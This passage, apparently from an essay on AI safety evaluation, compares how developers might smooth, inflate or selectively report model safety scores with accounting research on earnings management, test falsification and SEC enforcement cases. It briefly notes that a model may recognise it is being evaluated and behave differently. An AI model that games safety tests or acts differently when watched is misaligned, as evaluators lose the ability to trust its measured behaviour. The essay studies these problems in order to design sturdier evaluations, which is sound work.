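### Turning the measures into minimum standards

A proposal for the financial industry would attach consequences to tests like these. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft linked to the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, suggests that banks keep a profile of each AI agent they use. The profile would state how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. The bank could base the profile on its own documents, its own tests or tests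 run by an independent assessor.

The proposal takes its repeated-run measures from Rabanser and colleagues but reports them separately instead of combining them into one score. Testers must set minimum results, called floors, before testing, and an agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however well it does on average. For an agent that reviews possible money laundering, one suggested floor is that it never invents a fact in a draft report.

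The draft does not settle how many runs a test needs, and a requirement of zero failures means little without that number. An agent that invents a fact in 1% of independent runs would pass a 20-run test about 82% of the time, but a 200-run test only about 13%. Hsu and colleagues list the number of runs among their open research questions. They also acknowledge that banks and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably.

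With a floor, scores can vary between versions as long as they don't fall below it. If an agent has to recognise at least 90% of the requests that fall outside its job, successive versions scoring 99%, 92% and 97% all pass. Variation matters only when scores are close enough to the floor that a version might fail. Hsu and colleagues also treat a model update that could alter tested behaviour as a reason to void the profile or retest the agent. Under the European exemption, by contrast, similarity to an earlier model reduces the outside checks. But the draft doesn't specify which changes would need only limited retesting, and a developer might argue for a lighter test because the new version scored about the same as the old one.

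### Consistency across runs and across releases

For most uses, evaluators should reward consistency because users want it. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. Customers in identical circumstances would get different treatment, and the airline might face legal claims. Exceptions include brainstorming tools, which would be useless if they produced the same ideas every time, and Rabanser and colleagues let evaluators leave out measures that don't suit the purpose.

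A consistent model can still be harmful, as Rabanser and colleagues warn. In the experiment on harmful requests, the models were least stable at the highest temperature, yet they also complied with the fewest requests, 3.0%. A stability score can therefore move in the opposite direction from a safety score. The lower compliance may be due to less coherent responses, so it isn't a reason to prefer high temperatures.

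The objection also doesn't support rewarding a result for being close to the last release's. Suppose a model refuses the same 98 of 100 harmful requests on every run, and its successor refuses the same 80 on every run. Both have an outcome consistency of 1, although an evaluator who expected no change would be surprised by the 18-point drop. Two releases that each refuse every request 90% of the time wouldn't surprise the evaluator, but both would score only 0.64 for consistency.

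Rewarding consistency across runs could make smoothing harder. If a model's violation rate ranges from 1% to 4% over repeated runs, a developer can publish the run closest to the previous release's score, which isn't possible when every run gives 4%.

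## Why a rational evaluator may distrust a surprising result

An evaluator who sees an unexpected score has to judge both how safe the model is and how far to trust the process that produced the score. A very unexpected score is evidence about both, so even an unbiased evaluator may give an excellent result less credit than a fairly good one.

### Inferring reliability from one result

Suppose an evaluator expects a new model to refuse 90% of harmful requests. The evaluator thinks the developer's process is equally likely to be tight, with results that have a standard deviation of 1 point around the expected value, or loose, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If deviations follow a bell curve, the likelihood of a deviation *d* is proportional to (1/σ) exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. For a score of 90.5%, this gives 0.88 for a tight process and 0.33 for a loose one,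 so the chance that the process is loose is 0.33/(0.88 + 0.33), or about 27%. For a score of 93%, the likelihoods are 0.011 and 0.202, and the chance rises to about 95%.

The formula squares the deviation, so a score of 87% also gives 95%. A favourable surprise therefore lowers trust in the process as much as an unfavourable one of the same size.

To see how this affects a developer's incentives, suppose that 90% of any deviation reflects the model's real behaviour if the process is tight, but only 10% does if it is loose. Measurement error accounts for the rest. The evaluator then averages the two percentages, weighting each by how likely that case is.

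| Measured refusal rate | Chance that the process is loose | Evaluator's estimate of the true rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90.5% | 27% | 90.34% |
| 91% | 34% | 90.63% |
| 91.5% | 48% | 90.78% |
| 92% | 66% | 90.74% |
| 93% | 95% | 90.42% |

A developer that measured 93% would get more credit for reporting 91%. Similarly, a score of 89% lowers the estimate to 89.37%, but 87% lowers it only to 89.58%.

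Bond traders seem to judge the reliability of news partly by how surprising it is. *Price Adjustment to News with Uncertain Precision* models traders who infer the precision of news from the size of the surprise and from outside sources, which implies that prices need not move in proportion to the surprise. The reactions of Treasury bond futures to US employment figures confirmed the model's predictions.

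All of this depends on the evaluator being unsure how precise the process is. An evaluator who knew it was precise would estimate 92.7% after a score of 93%, and would always give more credit for a better score. Published margins of error remove only some of this uncertainty. For example, Anthropic's margin for Fable 5.1 doesn't cover the choice of whether to include a system prompt.

A history of predictable results also makes a surprising one less suspicious. If four earlier releases each came within half a point of expectations, the chance that the process is loose falls to about 2%, and a fifth score of 93% raises it only to 26%. This protects a developer whose process is tight, but it also gives a developer with a loose process a reason to make its early record look steady, provided the evaluator accepts that record without checking it.

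### Looking less risky and avoiding interference

*An Explanation for Accounting Income Smoothing* (Trueman and Titman, 1988) applies a similar argument to company profits. Lenders can't observe directly how volatile a business is, so they judge it partly from reported earnings. Suppose a company owes $5 million a year in interest and earns $20 million one year and $4 million the next. A lender who sees those figures knows that a year's earnings may not cover the interest. If the manager shifts $8 million of reported earnings from the first year to the second, both years show $12 million. The company then looks safer to lend to, because the lender can't tell it from one with a steady business.

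Evaluators of AI models also judge volatility from a published record, so that part of the argument carries over easily. The bookkeeping is harder to carry over, because a developer can't save two points of refusal rate from a good release and add them to a bad one. It can instead choose different measurements, or hold back a finished safety improvement for the next model. Managers who exaggerate profits also tend to report lower profits later, because they have already counted some of the later income. Exaggerating a safety score doesn't reduce later scores in this way. A developer that is willing to distort its record therefore has more reason to inflate it than to smooth it, unless evaluators penalise surprise itself.

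Managers may also smooth profits to protect their jobs. In *A Theory of Income and Dividend Smoothing Based on Incumbency Rents*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1995) assume that managers want to keep their position or avoid interference, and that people assessing a company's future weigh current performance more than past performance.

For example, suppose a board adds 70% of this year's profit to 30% of last year's, and intervenes if the total is below 10. A company that earned 10 last year earns 16 this year and 6 next year. The totals are 14.2 and 9, so the board intervenes in the second year. If the manager moves 4 of the profit from the first year to the second, the company reports 12 and 10, the totals are 11.4 and 10.6, and the board doesn't intervene. With equal weights, the original profits would have given totals of 13 and 11, so the manager would not have needed to move any profit.

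Safety evaluators have an even better reason than company boards to focus on recent results, because each release is a different model. A developer trying to avoid a longer review is also much like a manager trying to avoid interference from the board. But the threat is usually weaker, because a board can dismiss a manager, while many evaluators can only ask more questions or publish a critical report.

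Smoothing can sometimes make a record more informative. In *Performance Measure Manipulation*, Demski (1998) analysed a two-period model that limits what a manager can communicate, and found that manipulation may or may not be socially efficient, depending on how the underlying results vary. A manager who knows that a bad quarter was a fluke might convey this by reporting a result closer to normal. AI developers can rarely justify smoothing this way, since they can publish the strange score and explain it in the system card.

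### Reporting all the bad news at once

Kirschenheiter and Melumad (2002), in *Can 'Big Bath' and Earnings Smoothing Coexist as Equilibrium Financial Reporting Strategies?*, based a theory of reporting on how investors judge the precision of a company's earnings. Investors don't know this precision, and a larger surprise makes them think it is lower. The manager can report more or less than the company earned, up to a limit, and the difference reverses in the next period.

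When the news is slightly good, the manager may report a little more or a little less than the truth. As the news gets better, the manager holds back more of it, up to the limit. When the news is bad enough, the manager makes it look as bad as possible to report higher earnings later, which accountants call taking a "big bath". These results hold for naive investors who ignore manipulation and for sophisticated ones who correctly infer it.

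The refusal example shows this if a developer could move points between two releases and the evaluator judged each release separately. Scores of 93% and then 90% would raise the evaluator's two estimates by a total of 0.42 points, while two scores of 91.5% would raise them by a total of 1.56. Scores of 87% and then 90% would lower the estimates by a total of 0.42 points, while scores of 86% and then 91% would lower the first estimate by 0.41 and raise the second by 0.63.

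A company that writes off a factory this year has lower depreciation costs in later years, which raises its later reported profits. Safety scores don't reverse automatically in this way, but a developer could get a similar effect by introducing a harder test and a stricter grader in a release that already looks bad. The next score on the same test would then look like a recovery. This would be risky if the review board had set a minimum score, because a very bad result could block the release.

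*Discontinuity in Earnings Distributions* presents a related model for companies whose earnings strongly persist from one period to the next. The model predicts a cluster of reports just above the expected value and a gap just below it. The equivalent in system cards would be many scores slightly better than the previous model's and very few slightly worse.

### Manipulation that persists when nobody is fooled

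*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows why manipulation may continue even when everyone knows about it. In its model, a company's natural earnings are the sum of a lasting component, which drifts over time, and temporary noise. Managers can add *b* to this year's earnings by giving up *c*(*b*) next year, for instance by spending too little on client service, and investors can't see them do it. Each extra dollar costs more than the one before, and even the first costs 1 + *r* dollars next year, where *r* is the return that investors require. The company is therefore worth most if its managers take nothing from next year's earnings.

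Managers sell a fraction π of their shares at the current price, and investors give current earnings a weight α when they forecast later earnings. This weight is high when changes in earnings tend to last. Managers keep borrowing until

*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/*r*]

The left side is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year. If *r* and π are both 10% and α is 0.5, the right side is about 1.83, so managers will give up as much as $1.83 next year to show one more dollar now. If they sold no shares, they would give up no more than $1.10.

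Investors work this out, correct the reported earnings and value the company accurately, but managers still can't stop borrowing. If investors assume that earnings include $5 million of borrowed income, a manager who borrows nothing makes the company look $5 million poorer than it is. A manager would also gain by borrowing if investors assumed the report was honest. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma because both sides would prefer an honest report but neither can rely on it.

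These managers borrow the same amount every year, which inflates earnings rather than smoothing them, but the same trap could apply to smoothing. If evaluators assume that developers hide half of every surprise, an honest developer that reports a 2-point surprise will appear to have had a 4-point one.

Evaluators often can't see how many settings a developer tried, much as Stein's investors can't see the borrowing. Those investors can still correct the figures because they know the managers' incentives and costs. But an evaluator doesn't know how much a given developer cares about how a release is received, or how much freedom it had in choosing its tests. The evaluator will therefore correct some records too much and others too little, and people may be fooled.

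In Stein's model, managers have no incentive to borrow from future earnings if they don't care about the current share price or if investors can see the borrowing. The incentive is weaker when current earnings reveal little about later ones, as at a young biotechnology company. For AI, making the borrowing visible is probably the most practical of these options, because a developer that fixes and publishes its test settings in advance can hide much less. The developer could still neglect safety work that no published metric measures. Similarly, Stein says managers are more likely to cut spending that accounts don't show separately than spending on a visible factory.

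### How a good result raises the next target

A developer may also hold back good news because evaluators will expect equally good results next time. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) studied this problem in economic planning, where planners based an enterprise's next target partly on its current performance.

Suppose an enterprise earns $10 for each unit above its target, and the planner closes half the gap between target and output every year. One extra unit earns $10 now, but it raises the next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. So the enterprise loses $5 the next year, $2.50 the year after, and eventually almost $10 in total. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, the extra unit is worth only about $1.67 overall. A manager who expects to stay for many years therefore has little reason to exceed the target,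 despite the generous bonus.

When an evaluator compares each model's safety metrics with its predecessor's, a 99% refusal rate looks like a decline if the previous model scored 99.9%, but like progress if it scored 98%. A fixed minimum score doesn't have this effect, because exceeding it this year doesn't raise it next year.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment when there was no labour market competition, but competition nearly eliminated them. Competition between AI developers might have a similar effect if customers chose models by their safety scores, since a developer that hid an excellent result would help its rivals. This is doubtful while developers use different tests. The evidence from managers should also be treated cautiously, because *The Ratchet Effect*, a later study of managers and executives,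 shows that earlier tests could detect the effect where there was none.

The ratchet can affect real performance as well as reports. *A Theory of Income Smoothing When Insiders Know More Than Outsiders* (Acharya and Lambrecht, 2015) describes insiders who report the income that outsiders expect in order to avoid intervention. These insiders also invest too little and make too little effort, so that outsiders won't expect more later. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that delays a safety improvement to avoid raising expectations, which is worse than hiding the improvement. In the paper's model, good independent auditing reduces the problem. For AI, that might mean embedding outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees.

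### Designing tests for people who manipulate them

The accounting models mostly take the evaluator's way of judging as given. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, instead ask which test an evaluator should choose when it knows that the subject can secretly falsify the test's inputs. One of their examples is a car maker whose software reduces emissions only during testing. In their model, the subject always wants approval, and falsification costs more the further the false result is from the truth.

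When falsification is expensive, the evaluator does best by setting the passing score above the standard it cares about. Suppose a model should refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, and each point of falsification costs a developer a quarter of what approval is worth. The evaluator sets the passing score at 94%. A developer whose model is below 90% would have to spend more than approval is worth to pass, so it doesn't try. A developer whose model is between 90% and 94% pays to make up the difference. The test therefore approves all the acceptable models and no others, but only because some developers with acceptable models cheat. In many economic models, an evaluator can do equally well with a test that gives developers no reason to cheat, but Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that this isn't true here.

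If falsification is cheaper, even the best test makes mistakes. Suppose faking each percentage point costs the developer a twentieth of the value of approval, and true refusal rates are evenly spread between 70% and 100%. The passing score is now 100%, and the evaluator has to approve a model with a true rate of 85% a quarter of the time, since its developer would otherwise pay to fake a perfect score. If costs are even lower, the evaluator also has to reject some acceptable models. If falsification is free, the evaluator learns nothing from the test unless it can detect falsification.

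When the evaluator can detect falsification, the test can give results that lose value as falsification increases. In the 2020 version of their paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best test in this case gives the evaluator at least half the benefit of knowing the truth.

A developer facing such a test has no reason to make an excellent result look ordinary, because a higher score never reduces the chance of approval. But the reported scores may still be smooth. In the high-cost case, the developer would report 94% for each of three releases with true refusal rates of 91%, 93.5% and 90.5%. The approvals would be correct, but anyone using the scores to follow the models' behaviour would see no change.

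*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can get providers of non-compliant models to stay out of the market without driving away compliant ones. Providers pay an entry fee and choose a licence whose value depends on how their model performs on test data. The regulator wants non-compliant providers to expect a licence worth no more than the fee, and compliant providers to expect one worth more.

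They prove that this is possible only if the set of non-compliant evidence is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. The expected value of a licence for a mixture is the average of its values for the two models. If the licence is worth less than the fee for both models, it is also worth less than the fee for the mixture, so the regulator can't attract the mixture while keeping both models out. In one experiment, a regulator checked separately for three prohibited patterns of results, and a provider got a licence by mixing all three equally. A regulator that also prohibited the mixtures kept the provider out.

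The theorem counts against any rule that requires a score close to the last one. Suppose the last model refused 95% of harmful requests and the rule accepts averages between 93% and 97%. A provider could send half of the requests to a model that refuses 90% and half to one that refuses 100%. Neither model complies with the rule, but the mixture does because it averages 95%. No set of licences could admit the mixture and exclude both models. A rule that only requires an average above 93% avoids this problem and removes the reason to hide a very good result.

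Checklists are harder to enforce, because a provider that fails any one item is non-compliant and the combined set of failures is usually not convex. The regulator can also prohibit all mixtures of these failures, but this excludes some compliant providers. The theorem also assumes that the test data reflect how the model normally behaves, which may not be true if the model can tell it is being evaluated.

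In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study a platform that can show the same harmful content in several forms, for instance with different captions. If an automated detector gives those forms different scores, the platform can switch to the lowest-scoring form and improve its audit result without reducing harm. They propose grouping equivalent forms in advance and giving each form the highest score in its group. They prove that this method raises scores the least of any rule that treats equivalent forms equally and never lowers a score.

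The test used an artificial catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful ones. Each harmful item appeared in an original and a disguised form. The platform maximised its own benefit while keeping its average score within a limit.

| Limit on the average score | Harmful share with direct scoring | Harmful share with highest-in-group scoring |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
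| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

The second rule also caps the harmful share. If every harmful group has a highest score of at least α, the harmful share can't exceed the average score divided by α, whatever the platform does. In the example, α is 0.85, so limiting the average score to 0.20 guarantees a harmful share of at most 23.5%. The guarantee requires correct groups, because a platform could concentrate on a single harmful item that the auditor had wrongly labelled harmless.

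An AI evaluator could judge each release by its worst result across test settings. Suppose one release has a violation rate of 3% without a system prompt and 1% with it, and the next has 6% and 3%. A developer that chooses which setting to report can report 3% both times. Using the worst result gives 3% and then 6%, so the developer gains nothing by choosing between settings, as long as the evaluator fixed the list of settings in advance and received every result.

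Burnat and Davidson leave sampling error out of their analysis, but it matters here because the worst of several noisy results usually overstates the true violation rate. If a model's true violation rate is 3% in each of ten settings and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the worst result will average about 3.8%. More runs in each setting would reduce this error. Without them, the evaluator could mistake bad luck in one setting for a real change in the model.

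## What accounting research found about smoothed earnings

Company accounts are a good place to test theories of smoothing because thousands of companies regularly publish both their profits and their cash flows. The two differ in any one year. If a shop delivers a $1,000 sofa in December and the customer pays in January, the sale counts towards December's profit although no money has arrived. Accruals are the entries that account for such differences. Many are estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and managers can smooth profit by adjusting them. Managers can also change what the company actually spends or sells, which accounting researchers call real earnings management.

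### Moving profit from a good year to a bad one

A company that sells washing machines under warranty records the expected cost of repairs in the year of the sale. This creates a reserve that later pays for the actual repairs. Suppose a manufacturer with honest estimates would earn $16 million, $10 million and $4 million in three successive years. Its managers want a steadier record, so in the first year they overestimate repair costs by $6 million. In the third year they decide that repairs will cost less than they thought, and release the extra reserve into profit.

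| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Profit with honest estimates | 16 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| Added to or released from the extra reserve | +6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Reported profit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Extra reserve at the end of the year | 6 | 6 | 0 | |

The company receives and spends the same cash either way, and the total profit is correct. But actual profit fell by three quarters, while a reader of the accounts sees no change. If the fourth year also brings in only $4 million, the managers have no reserve left. Reported profit then drops from $10 million to $4 million, and investors learn all at once about a decline that began two years earlier.

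The managers could instead have cut advertising in the third year. That requires no false estimate, but it can cost the company more. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) gives the example of a company that spends $100 too little on advertising and loses $110 of sales the next year. If it had instead understated its bad debts by $10, its later profit would fall by only $10.

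### What finance executives told researchers

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, about 10% of those they approached, and interviewed 20. Asked to choose between smooth and bumpy earnings with the same cash flows, 96.9% preferred smooth earnings. Among executives of public companies, 78% would sacrifice some of the company's value to avoid bumpy earnings: 52% a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount. Only 7.7% of executives at technology companies would sacrifice nothing.

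Most of the executives thought smooth earnings make a company look less risky to investors (88.7%) and easier to forecast (79.7%). Only 24.3% thought smoothness clarifies a company's true economic performance, and 26.0% disagreed. Yet 46.5% thought it promotes a reputation for transparent and accurate reporting, so some of them apparently believe smoothing can improve that reputation without making the company's true performance clearer.

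One question tested whether the executives would turn down a worthwhile project to meet analysts' earnings forecasts. The project would return 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%, so the company should take it. The executives gave an average probability of 80% that they would go ahead if the project left earnings exactly at the forecast, and 59% if it pushed earnings ten cents a share below it.

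The interviews support some of the theory about why surprises are harmful. Several executives would rather meet a forecast or beat it slightly than beat it by a wide margin every quarter, because large positive surprises could damage their credibility and lead analysts to expect more next time. A company that misses its forecast faces long questioning from analysts. Investors also assume that most companies can "find the money" to reach a target, so missing by a cent or two suggests hidden trouble. Similarly, in Stein's model, a company whose manager reports honestly looks worse than it is.

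Executives can also reduce surprises without changing reported earnings. About 81% of those surveyed guided analysts towards an earnings figure to some degree, and most of those interviewed guided them to a figure below the company's internal target. An AI developer could similarly warn evaluators before a release that a score will fall, which is good disclosure if the warning is accurate.

The survey measures what executives say they would do. The ones who answered may differ from the 90% who didn't, and a "small" sacrifice could mean almost anything. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* later claimed that companies lose more value by striving for earnings targets than investors lost in recent high-profile frauds. That may be true, but answers such as "small" and "moderate" are a weak basis for comparing dollar amounts. A third of the executives filled in the survey at a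 conference in November 2003, soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The executives said they preferred spending cuts to accounting adjustments, but Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the executives may just have been more willing to admit to the cuts.

*Earnings quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 169 chief financial officers of public companies, who estimated on average that about 20% of companies manage their earnings in any given period. *The misrepresentation of earnings* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2016) combined these answers with those of officers at private companies, nearly 400 in all. The estimate was again 20%, and the officers put the typical distortion at 10% of reported earnings. If both figures are right, the average distortion across all companies is only about 2%. The officers were mostly guessing about other companies, though they know better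 than outsiders what is possible. They also described high-quality earnings as sustainable and repeatable, so their idea of quality already includes a preference for steadiness.

### Too few small losses

In 1997, Burgstahler and Dichev looked for signs of manipulation in companies' published profits. They divided each company's annual profit by its market value, sorted the results into narrow bands and counted the companies in each band. Without manipulation, the count in one band should be close to the average of its two neighbours. If the neighbours contain 200 and 300 companies, the band between them should contain about 250.

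In "Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses" (1997), Burgstahler and Dichev found far fewer companies with small losses than a smooth distribution of earnings would predict, and far more with small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit. They found a similar gap for profits slightly below the previous year's, and estimated that 8% to 12% of companies facing a small decline had turned it into an increase. Avoiding a decline is closer to what an AI developer might do when evaluators compare each model with its predecessor. Both gaps are evidence that managers improve weak results, but not that they hold back strong ones, which smoothing also involves.

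Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that the gap at zero came mostly from how researchers handled the data. Investors pay less for shares in companies that lose money. Suppose one company earns a cent per share and its shares cost $1, while another loses a cent per share and its shares cost 50 cents. When researchers divide earnings by share price, the profit becomes 1% and the loss becomes −2%. This moves the small loss further from zero, which could create a gap without any manipulation. They also blamed how researchers selected companies. The gap disappeared when Durtschi and Easton changed these choices.

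Burgstahler and Chuk (2014), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the changes had hidden a real gap. In their data from 1990 to 2009, the median company was worth $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of the sample and $1,983 million in the largest. If each could shift its profit by 1% of its value, the small company could move $75,000 and the large one almost $20 million. With bands $100,000 wide, the large companies that escaped a loss would have come from up to 200 different bands, so no single band would look empty. When Burgstahler and Chuk widened the bands in proportion to company size, they found significant gaps in the three upper quarters, but the evidence for the smallest companies was inconclusive.

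*An alternative approach to detect earnings management* describes a test that doesn't depend on the width of the bands. The test found gaps at zero whether or not earnings were divided by company size. It found none in estimates of what the companies would have earned without discretionary accounting choices, which is hard to explain if the gap is an artefact. Some innocent causes probably contribute too. For instance, income tax moves small profits closer to zero but has less effect on small losses, and one-off charges push losses further from zero.

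The gap's disappearance may be the strongest reply to Durtschi and Easton. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the gap vanished soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on audits and internal controls, and had not returned. If researchers' methods had created the gap, it should have survived, because those methods did not change in 2002. The law is a plausible cause, but Enron's collapse made managers and auditors more careful at about the same time.

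*Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) covers about 223,000 annual and 830,000 quarterly profit figures from 1980 to 2020. The gap at zero disappeared from the annual figures after the Act but persisted in the quarterly ones, which US companies can publish without an audit. This suggests that manipulation moved to, or stayed in, the reports that receive less checking. Developers can publish most safety metrics, like quarterly results, without an outside audit.

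### Discounts, overproduction and spending cuts

Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, studied companies that seemed to have narrowly avoided an annual loss. These companies showed signs of offering discounts to increase sales, cutting discretionary spending and producing more goods than they needed.

Overproduction raises profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. A factory with fixed costs of $1 million that makes and sells 100,000 units charges $10 of those costs against each sale. If it makes 125,000 units and still sells 100,000, it charges only $8 against each sale. Profit rises by $200,000 because that part of the fixed costs is recorded in the value of the unsold goods.

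To detect such behaviour, Roychowdhury estimated normal levels of cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending, and looked for departures from them. A company in trouble might well offer discounts and cut its budgets anyway, so unusual spending doesn't reveal the motive. Companies with sophisticated investors showed less of this behaviour, which fits manipulation better than it fits ordinary cost-cutting, though such companies may differ in other ways.

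Gerakos and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking at companies' later results. Profit that managers have shifted should reverse over time, through accruals if they adjusted an estimate and mostly through cash if they cut useful spending. Among companies whose annual profits rose slightly without any growth in sales, the later results fitted a mixture of about 65% accrual adjustments and 35% real actions. When the researchers compared companies that had just met or beaten analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts with those that had just missed, they found evidence of accrual adjustments only. This makes sense because managers have little time to change a company's operations at the end of a quarter.

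The 65% and 35% are estimates from the best fit of a model that assumes manipulation reverses in the next period, not direct observations of what managers did. The paper also addresses scepticism within its own field. Ball argued in 2013 that accounting researchers had been too ready to believe that earnings management was "rife", and asked how academics could detect distortions from public data when auditors with far better information apparently couldn't. One possible answer is that a pattern can be visible across thousands of companies even if every individual case looks innocent, though the pattern doesn't show which companies manipulated their earnings.

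### Whether smoothing informs or misleads investors

Smoothing might help investors if managers use it to remove temporary ups and downs. Tucker and Zarowin tested this in *Does Income Smoothing Improve Earnings Informativeness?* (2006). They classed a company as a heavy smoother if its discretionary accruals tended to move in the opposite direction to its underlying profit. A company's change in share price that year revealed more about its future earnings if it was a heavy smoother than if it was a light one. The result held when they separated future earnings into cash flows and accruals, so investors were probably not just predicting more smoothing.

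*Earnings Smoothing* (2017), by Chen, Kim and Yao, found that companies that smooth their earnings more are more likely to suffer a sudden crash in their share price. The washing machine manufacturer shows why this could happen. Its managers can hide a decline while the reserve lasts, but when it runs out, investors learn of several years of bad news at once. However, companies already heading for trouble may smooth more, so the association doesn't prove that smoothing causes crashes.

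Both findings can be true. If most downturns are temporary, smoothed earnings are usually a better guide to the future than raw ones, but they are much worse in the few cases where the downturn lasts. Research on average informativeness mostly captures the temporary downturns, while research on crashes focuses on the lasting ones. For safety metrics the rare case matters more, because evaluators care about tail risk at least as much as about a model's typical behaviour. The benign account also gets little support from Graham and colleagues' survey, in which few executives thought smooth earnings clarify true performance.

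### Whether investors pay for steadiness

In that survey, 57.1% of executives believed that investors accept a lower return from a company with smooth earnings. If so, companies would be directly rewarded for smoothing, because they could raise money more cheaply.

In *Costs of Equity and Earnings Attributes* (2004), Francis, LaFond and colleagues seemed to confirm the belief. They compared seven qualities of earnings, including smoothness, which they measured by how much earnings vary relative to cash flows. Companies with smoother earnings generally had a lower cost of equity, the return shareholders require. Nobody can observe that return directly, so the researchers inferred it from current share prices and analysts' price targets.

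McInnis challenged this in *Earnings Smoothness, Average Returns, and Implied Cost of Equity Capital* (2010). If investors demand higher returns from companies with volatile earnings, those companies' shares should earn more on average. McInnis found no relation between smoothness and actual returns over about 30 years. The earlier result came mainly from analysts who were too optimistic about volatile companies. Suppose a share costs $100 and will probably be worth $110 in a year, but an analyst predicts $115. A researcher who trusts the analyst will infer that shareholders require a 15% return, when they expect 10%.

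Average returns are noisy, so McInnis may have missed a small reward for smoothness. Still, the finding makes it doubtful that shareholders pay for smoothness itself. Managers who believe in the reward will smooth their earnings whether or not it exists, and they may have other reasons, such as avoiding hostile questions from analysts. Similarly, an AI developer might smooth its safety metrics because it expects evaluators to punish surprises, even if careful evaluators wouldn't.

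### Missing fours and the SEC's cases

US companies report earnings per share (EPS) to the nearest cent. A company that earned 27.4 cents per share reports 27, but one that earned 27.5 reports 28, so a manager can sometimes raise reported EPS by a cent by adding only a tenth of a cent to the actual figure. *Quadrophobia* (2022), a study of this practice, recalculated EPS from the accounts and looked at the first digit after the decimal point in cents. Each digit should appear about 10% of the time, but there were too few fours. In an earlier version of the study, fours made up 8.5% of these digits from 1980 to 2013, according to *Quarterly EPS Guidance Targeted, and Quadrophobia Allegedly Investigated*, by the law firm Davis Polk.

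The study's online appendix shows the opposite pattern for companies with losses. Digits from one to four are too common and digits from five to nine too rare, because a loss looks better when it is rounded down. The shortage of fours at profitable companies was linked to accruals in working capital, such as estimates of unpaid bills, but not to real changes in spending, such as advertising cuts, which managers can no longer make by the time they calculate EPS.

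A company with a history of missing fours was more likely to restate its accounts, face an SEC enforcement action or be sued by investors. SEC economists repeated parts of the work and found similar results, according to Fox Business' *SEC probes whether companies rounded up earnings*.

Rounding is much better evidence about companies in general than about any one company. It takes about 1,600 reports for a fall from 10% to 8.5% to be two standard errors from chance. The consultancy StoneTurn, in *SEC Continues Enforcement Under Its EPS Initiative*, suggested that Healthcare Services Group may have attracted the SEC's attention by rounding up in 12 of 19 quarters. A company that never manipulated its numbers would round up at least that often about 18% of the time, so the pattern might justify a closer look but would be a poor basis for an accusation.

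The SEC's EPS Initiative uses data analysis to decide where to look more closely. It led to these five cases between September 2020 and February 2023.

| Company | Announced | Company's penalty | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Fulton Financial | September 2020 | $1.5 million | Kept an allowance through two good quarters and reversed it in a weak one |
| Interface | September 2020 | $5 million | Made unsupported adjustments, often when it was about to miss forecasts |
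| Healthcare Services Group | August 2021 | $6 million | Recorded the cost of legal settlements too late |
| Rollins | April 2022 | $8 million | Cut reserves by enough to round EPS up by a cent |
| Gentex | February 2023 | $4 million | Reduced a bonus accrual to meet forecasts |

Fulton, a bank, is the closest match to the washing machine example. In late 2016 and early 2017, when it was on course to meet or beat analysts' forecasts, it carried an allowance that lowered the value of its mortgage servicing rights, contrary to the valuation method in its own filings. Fulton reversed the allowance in mid-2017, which added a cent to earnings per share in a quarter that would otherwise have fallen short of forecasts. The SEC (2020) said this created "the misleading appearance of consistent earnings across multiple reporting periods." The law firm Covington noted in *SEC Targets Small Accounting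 Adjustments in First Enforcement Actions* (2020) that the SEC did not find that Fulton had committed fraud.

In the other four cases, the SEC described managers raising weak results. Interface, which makes carpets, did so in five consecutive quarters. According to the SEC's order, Gentex's chief accounting officer recorded $300,000 for an executive bonus programme, realised that this would make the company miss its forecast, and cut the amount by $200,000 the next day. The law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2023) reported that Gentex would have missed the forecast by one cent without the cut.

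These cases mainly involve inflated earnings, but raising earnings only in weak quarters also makes a record look steadier. Rollins, a pest control company, had often publicly praised the consistency of its earnings growth, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *SEC Announces Settled Enforcement Action Alleging Management Of Earnings Figures* (2022). When the SEC (2021) announced the Healthcare Services Group case, its enforcement director promised to keep targeting practices that "mask volatility in financial performance".

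Five settlements are weak evidence of how common smoothing is. But they are stronger evidence about the companies involved than any statistical pattern, because investigators could see internal forecasts, the adjustments and the order in which managers made them. Gentex's published earnings alone would not have revealed that the company changed its accrual overnight.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

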